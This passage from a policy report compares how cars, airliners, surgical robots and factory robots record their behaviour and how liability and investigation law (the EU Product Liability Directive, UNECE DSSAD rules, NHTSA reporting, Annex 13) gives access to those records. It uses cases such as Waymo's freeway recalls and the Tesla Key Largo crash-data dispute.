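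The delegated acts probably won't cover the bracket VLA either. Its purpose is automation, and the separate safety controller is there to keep its failures from endangering anyone. A dropped bracket could still break a toe, which might bring the VLA under the second part of the definition. However, the AI Act also makes the high-risk class depend on whether product law requires an outside assessment, and the Machinery Regulation requires one only for learned systems that ensure safety functions. The two laws therefore leave out much the same systems, which in most cells will include the network that decides where the arm goes.

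### Evidence in a damages claim

Liability law gives injured people a better chance of seeing the logs. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An operator whose hand was hit by the arm could sue the maker of the robot or the supplier of the VLA. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns that responsibility might extend to data annotators and companies that train algorithms. The directive doesn't cover property used only for work, so the factory could not use it to claim for a smashed fixture.

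Once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, in which case a maker could not just hand over a large volume of joint readings.

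The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive shifts part of that burden in several situations:

- If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The same presumption follows if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
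- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut each of these. The last one matters most for an unreadable network. The directive's recitals mention machine learning as a source of such complexity. They add that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof would be excessively difficult, so the manufacturer bears part of the burden of the network's opacity.

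This gives a manufacturer a reason to save more than the Machinery Regulation requires. If it has the action chunks, the target and measured positions and the safety controller's record, it might be able to show that the VLA commanded a slow, correct movement and that someone had disabled the scanner. Without them, it would have little evidence to rebut a presumption. But the claimant might use the same records to prove their case. A company that expects its records to be mostly damaging has an incentive to record less, and the directive doesn't clearly remove that incentive, because a court can't order a company to disclose action chunks that nobody saved.

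The disclosure duty falls on the defendant, usually the manufacturer, but the logs may be on the factory's computer. The operator's employer is not liable under the directive merely for using the robot, so the claimant may have to get the employer's records through national court procedure or the authorities who investigate workplace accidents.

### The United States and China

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules about guarding machines, isolating their power during maintenance and keeping workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.

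Employers must report a work-related death within eight hours and an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours. Most larger employers must also keep injury records for five years. These records describe the injury and its circumstances, but an employer can complete them without saving the robot's joint positions.

American courts go further once a dispute begins. Each side can usually demand relevant documents and data from the other, and can subpoena them from outsiders, which would include logs held by the factory. A company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence. If it destroys data to keep it from the other side, the court may presume the data was unfavourable. The duty covers only existing data, so here too a company that never saved the action chunks would have none to hand over.

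China bases its national safety standards for industrial robots largely on ISO 10218. Its Work Safety Law, as amended in 2021, prohibits businesses from switching off or damaging monitoring, alarm or protective equipment that directly concerns production safety, and from falsifying, concealing or destroying the related data. An owner who deleted the people scanner's record after an accident would probably break that rule. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs of the network's operation and security for at least six months, but these would show who connected to the robot's computer, not what the arm did.

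## What road vehicles, aircraft and surgical robots record

The Machinery Regulation requires logs but does not list the fields they must contain. Regulators of cars and aircraft have been much more specific, and courts and accident investigators have used the resulting records for years, so there is evidence of how well such records work.

### Crash recorders and mode recorders in cars

Most new cars have an event data recorder (EDR), usually inside the airbag computer. It holds the last few seconds of speed, braking and similar signals, and saves them in a crash. US rules long required five seconds of speed data at two readings a second. A 2024 rule raises this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second for later models. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 14 m between readings at the old rate and 3 m at the new one.

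An event data recorder (EDR) captures what the car and driver did, but not why any software acted. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, point out that an EDR typically saves data only if the crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so a collision with a cyclist may leave no record.

The EUR-Lex text of UN Regulation 160 excludes the car's identification number, its location, and the date and time of the crash from the recorded data. That protects the driver's privacy, but an investigator has to show by other means which crash the recording belongs to. The European Union lets national authorities get the data for accident research. In the United States the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order. A pedestrian hit by the car has no automatic right to the data.

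An EDR of this kind may not show whether the driver or the software was in control. A second recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), is meant to show this. Regulation 157 of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) requires one for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver steering. The DSSAD adds an entry whenever the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry holds a code, a reason from a fixed list where one applies, the date and the time to the second. The software version must also be identifiable.

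An invented log might run as follows:

- 14:32:05, request to take over, driver unavailable
- 14:32:15, minimum-risk manoeuvre begins
- 14:32:21, collision

The log shows that the driver did not take over in the 16 seconds before the impact, but it has no speeds, steering angles or images. Its clock may be off by a second, and a car at 130 km/h covers 36 m in that time, so the log is hard to match to a roadside camera. But the regulation requires entries with the same timestamp to show their order.

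The "reason" in these entries is the cause of a change of mode, such as the driver unbuckling. Ordinary software can report that accurately, but the fixed list has no code for why the car steered left. A DSSAD also records far less detail than a motion log. UNECE's working party equates 2,500 timestamps with about six months of driving, while the VLA in the bracket cell makes that many decisions in 17 minutes.

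Some of the rules would still suit a factory. The lane-keeping system can't switch on unless the recorder is working, and the bracket cell's safety controller could likewise prevent the arm from starting until the force log is running. A DSSAD must also resist tampering, survive a standard crash test and be readable through the car's diagnostic port.

National law governs access to the data. A UNECE working party agreed that people could use the data in liability claims, but that this was not the main purpose. In Great Britain, the main legal effect may still be on liability. Chen and Hynd explain that an entry can establish that the company behind the automated system is responsible, rather than the person in the driver's seat.

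### The new UN rules and American crash reports

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, draft regulation 185, is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

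The new recorder is meant to hold much more than mode changes. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* describes time series of the vehicle's motion and sensor information around events such as collisions. A correction in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), proposed in April, makes camera images mandatory for the 7 seconds before and the 7 seconds after the trigger. Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government on the data fields, want investigators to be able to find inconsistencies between the system's planned actions, its actual actions and its maker's earlier safety claims. In the bracket cell, investigators would compare the saved action chunk with the measured motion and with the supplier's specification.

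The United States relies more on reports. A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. According to NHTSA, reports of the more serious crashes are due within five calendar days, and reports of other crashes of fully automated vehicles are due monthly. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* adds that a crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A handover to the driver just before impact therefore doesn't exempt a company from reporting.

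Anyone can download the published reports, but they contain the company's account of a crash, not the car's log. They also omit the miles driven, so they can't be used alone to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA warns that companies sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) sets out a common log format and argues that, without a human driver, the automated system may be the only source of information about a collision. SAE standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

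### Waymo's average and its closed lanes

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, probably has the best published safety record of any machine that relies heavily on learned models. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Outsiders can check the crashes against federal reports. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because American drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance.

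In November 2026, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways. The state said that three of them had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and then issued two recalls. They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no remedy ready, and the other concerned police hand signals.

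Both records can be accurate. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so a situation that arises once in 100,000 rides arises about five times a week. If the cars mishandled it every time, 99.999% of rides would still be free of the fault. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed lanes, so they did not affect the crash figures. The federal order requires companies to report crashes, so they do not have to report a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything.

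The fault was already known by November. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes what appears to be an earlier recall, after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. If it was earlier, the first remedy did not solve the problem, and the miles driven before that remedy were poor evidence that it would. California could act on the fact that several cars had entered the closures, without knowing why the network had misjudged them.

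### A crash recording that went missing

On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Tesla Model S went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he reached for a phone he had dropped. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, reconstruct what happened to the crash data.

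The car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" containing what its cameras had detected. According to Electrek (2025), the upload happened within about three minutes of the crash. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody had probably deleted the copy on the server too. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted.

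For years the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the snapshot, and Tesla said it did not have it. In 2024 they got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but the hacker refused because that could trigger an update that overwrote the evidence. He worked instead from an exact copy of the computer's memory, and within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

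The plaintiffs turned the data into a video for the jury. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and, later, a pedestrian at 116 feet, while planning a path through the place where the couple stood. Without the snapshot, the plaintiffs could still have proved the speed and the impact, but they could hardly have proved that the car had detected someone and kept planning a path through them.

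Both sides said the video helped them. Tesla's lawyer argued that it showed McGee had plenty of time to react. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in only about 1.9 seconds and 116 feet in about 1.3. Whether the lawyer was right depends on how early an attentive person would have noticed that the road was ending, and a record of the car's detections can't show that.

The jury put a third of the liability on Tesla and awarded $243 million against it. The judge, Beth Bloom, did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but made it repay the plaintiffs' recovery expenses. The effect of the data on the verdict is hard to separate from the effect of their disappearance. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions the suggestions of deleted data when it discusses the punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict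 in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending.

The detections and the planned path came from inside the software, so the record covered more than behaviour. People could understand them because engineers had given the system separate outputs for "pedestrian" and "path". An end-to-end VLA has a planned path, the action chunk, but may have no output that means "hand detected". If the bracket arm struck someone, investigators could use the saved chunk to prove that the VLA had planned to move through that spot, but probably not that it had registered the hand.

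The recording's format was also an obstacle. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the autonomous-vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman calls it proprietary and "super painful" to extract, and advises people to make sure nobody touches the computer after a serious crash. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not recover the data from such a crash today.

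Records can also clear a manufacturer. In a later case, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Pedal position is a very simple signal. The finding is easier to trust because neither Tesla nor the victim's lawyers made it.

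### Flight recorders and routine monitoring

An airliner carries a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder. The flight data recorder keeps at least 25 hours of measurements. American rules require newer airliners to record 88 parameters, and many aircraft record over a thousand. These include the pilots' inputs, the positions of the control surfaces and the autopilot's modes, so an investigator can compare the commands with what the aircraft did.

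Investigators needed a recording of the aircraft's behaviour after Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. It showed that two sensors measuring the angle of the wing to the airflow had disagreed by about 20 degrees, and that the aircraft had repeatedly trimmed itself nose-down while the pilots tried to correct it. Engineers could then examine the design of the software responsible, called MCAS, and establish that it had relied on only one of the two sensors. If a neural network had trimmed the aircraft, the recording would have looked much the same. Investigators could have replayed the network with the faulty reading corrected and found that the reading mattered, but they would have had no written rule to look up.

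Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, an international aviation treaty, requires the country where an accident happens to open an investigation. The investigation's only aim is to prevent further accidents. The countries where the aircraft was designed and built can take part, so the manufacturer's engineers help interpret the data but don't run the inquiry. The final report is normally public, but access to the raw recordings, especially of voices, is much more restricted. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages trials, though lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings.

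Airlines don't wait for accidents to read their data. In flight-data monitoring, software checks ordinary flights against set limits. A typical one is that below 1,000 feet above the runway, an aircraft should descend at no more than 1,000 feet a minute. In the notation of Signal Temporal Logic, this is

always ( if height < 1,000, then descent rate ≤ 1,000 )

and a flight that reaches 1,300 feet a minute breaks the limit by 300. One such flight may mean little. If a tenth of the approaches to one runway break the limit, the airline may need to change the procedure there. International standards require a monitoring programme for large airliners, although American airlines take part voluntarily.

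Pilots accept flight data monitoring partly because airlines agree not to punish them for what it reveals, except in serious cases. Often only one trusted person, the gatekeeper, can link a flight to its crew. A factory could make the same arrangement for its safety log, which would answer much of the objection that cameras and records of robot stops let managers track workers.

### What European aviation guidance asks of machine learning

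The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Level 1 systems assist people and Level 2 systems work with them as a team. The paper is non-binding guidance for applicants and does not cover systems that continue learning in service.

EASA asks for both kinds of record. The applicant should provide a way to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for. For the bracket cell, that might mean flagging an image of an oily bracket if the training data included no oily brackets.

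The paper separates explanations for the crew, who may have seconds to act on them, from explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators. How much explanation a system needs depends on its task. This is sensible, but it doesn't make large networks easier to explain. An applicant can meet the recording objective by saving inputs, outputs and software versions. If it also has to explain why a large network produced a particular output, it will have to rely on the same unreliable methods as a robot maker.

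### Instrument logs in surgery

Most surgical robots carry out a surgeon's movements rather than choosing their own. With the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive, a surgeon moves two hand controllers and the instruments copy the movement on a smaller scale. The system can log the positions of the controllers and instruments, along with camera movements, pedal presses and faults. This record of human commands and the resulting motion is about as complete as a record of behaviour can be, except that older da Vinci instruments don't measure how hard they pull on tissue.

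Researchers use these logs to assess skill. JIGSAWS, a public data set from Johns Hopkins University and Intuitive, contains 76 motion values recorded 30 times a second while eight surgeons sutured, tied knots and passed needles on a bench model. Experts tend to move their instruments over shorter paths with fewer pauses, and software trained on the recordings can often distinguish experts from novices. It does worse on surgeons who were not in its training data, as one would expect with a sample of eight.

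Hung and colleagues reported in 2018 that motion data from 78 prostate operations predicted with 87% accuracy whether a patient would have a long hospital stay. This result links the motion to an outcome patients care about, but difficult anatomy can cause both awkward movements and a slow recovery.

Surgical robots' logs are harder to get after an injury. American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports. Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) counted 10,624 reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Many reports are short narratives, and in some, the manufacturer Intuitive says it reviewed the system's log. The log is not attached, so readers cannot check the company's account of it. The log is not usually part of the patient's medical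 record, and an injured patient may need a court order to get it.

A learned controller changes what investigators can establish from such a log. If an instrument nicks an artery today, they can compare its movements with those of the hand controller. If the two match, the surgeon made the movement, and investigators can ask why. If a network made it, nobody can explain why, and the log needs the images, the starting noise and the action chunk instead of the hand movement. It also needs something like a DSSAD entry for every handover, because otherwise a surgeon who takes control half a second before the injury may be blamed for it.

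Skill scores would also need new validation for learned controllers. A short, smooth path is a sign of skill in people because it takes practice, but a network can produce one from its first day, even while moving towards the wrong vessel.

Some designs produce intermediate instructions that can be recorded. In SRT-H, a surgical system that Johns Hopkins researchers described in 2025, one network issues short written instructions and a second turns them into motion. Each instruction affects what the robot does next, so it is worth logging as a decision, although why the first network chose it remains unknown. The researchers reported that SRT-H clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders outside the body without human help, but eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence.

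### What factory robotics lacks

The table compares the usual arrangements. Cars and surgical robots vary most between countries, so it gives the American position on reporting for both.

| | Cars | Airliners | Surgical robots | Factory robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent investigator | Police for most crashes, a national board for a few | A national board for every accident | Rarely a specialist body | Labour inspectors, who seldom specialise in robot software |
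| Compulsory reports | Crashes of automated vehicles | Accidents and serious incidents, even without injury | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Mainly serious injuries to workers |
| Shared format | For crash recorders and DSSAD, but not for makers' own logs | Mostly standard recorders, with documents for decoding them | Makers' own formats | Makers' own formats |
| Access for injured people | Often needs the owner's consent or a court order | Public report, restricted recordings | Often needs a court order | Often needs a court order |

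Factory robotics has no specialist investigator, no shared log format and no requirement to report dangerous failures that hurt nobody. It is less unusual in giving injured people limited access to records, since even in aviation a bereaved family receives a report but not the recordings.

A robot maker could fairly object that aviation is a poor model. There are only a few large aircraft manufacturers, and accidents are rare enough to investigate one by one. More than four million industrial robots are in use, in cells that differ from one factory to the next. A labour inspector can find the cause of most injuries around them without reading a neural network's log, so a board that investigated every minor injury would waste money.

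The NTSB's work on cars is a better precedent, because the agency investigates only a few crashes that may hold lessons for others. A similar body could investigate perhaps a dozen robot accidents a year in which a learned controller had commanded the motion. It would need the recording format to be in place first. Otherwise each inquiry would start with someone trying to decode a proprietary memory chip, as the Key Largo inquiry did.

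Reports of harmless failures would probably prevent more injuries than the investigations. If 30 factories each had one arm that pressed too hard on oily brackets, each would see a single odd event and have no reason to suspect the model. A supplier that received all 30 reports would see a pattern. At present, the supplier can ask for these reports in its contracts, but factories have no duty to send them, and the supplier has no duty to warn other factories that use the model.
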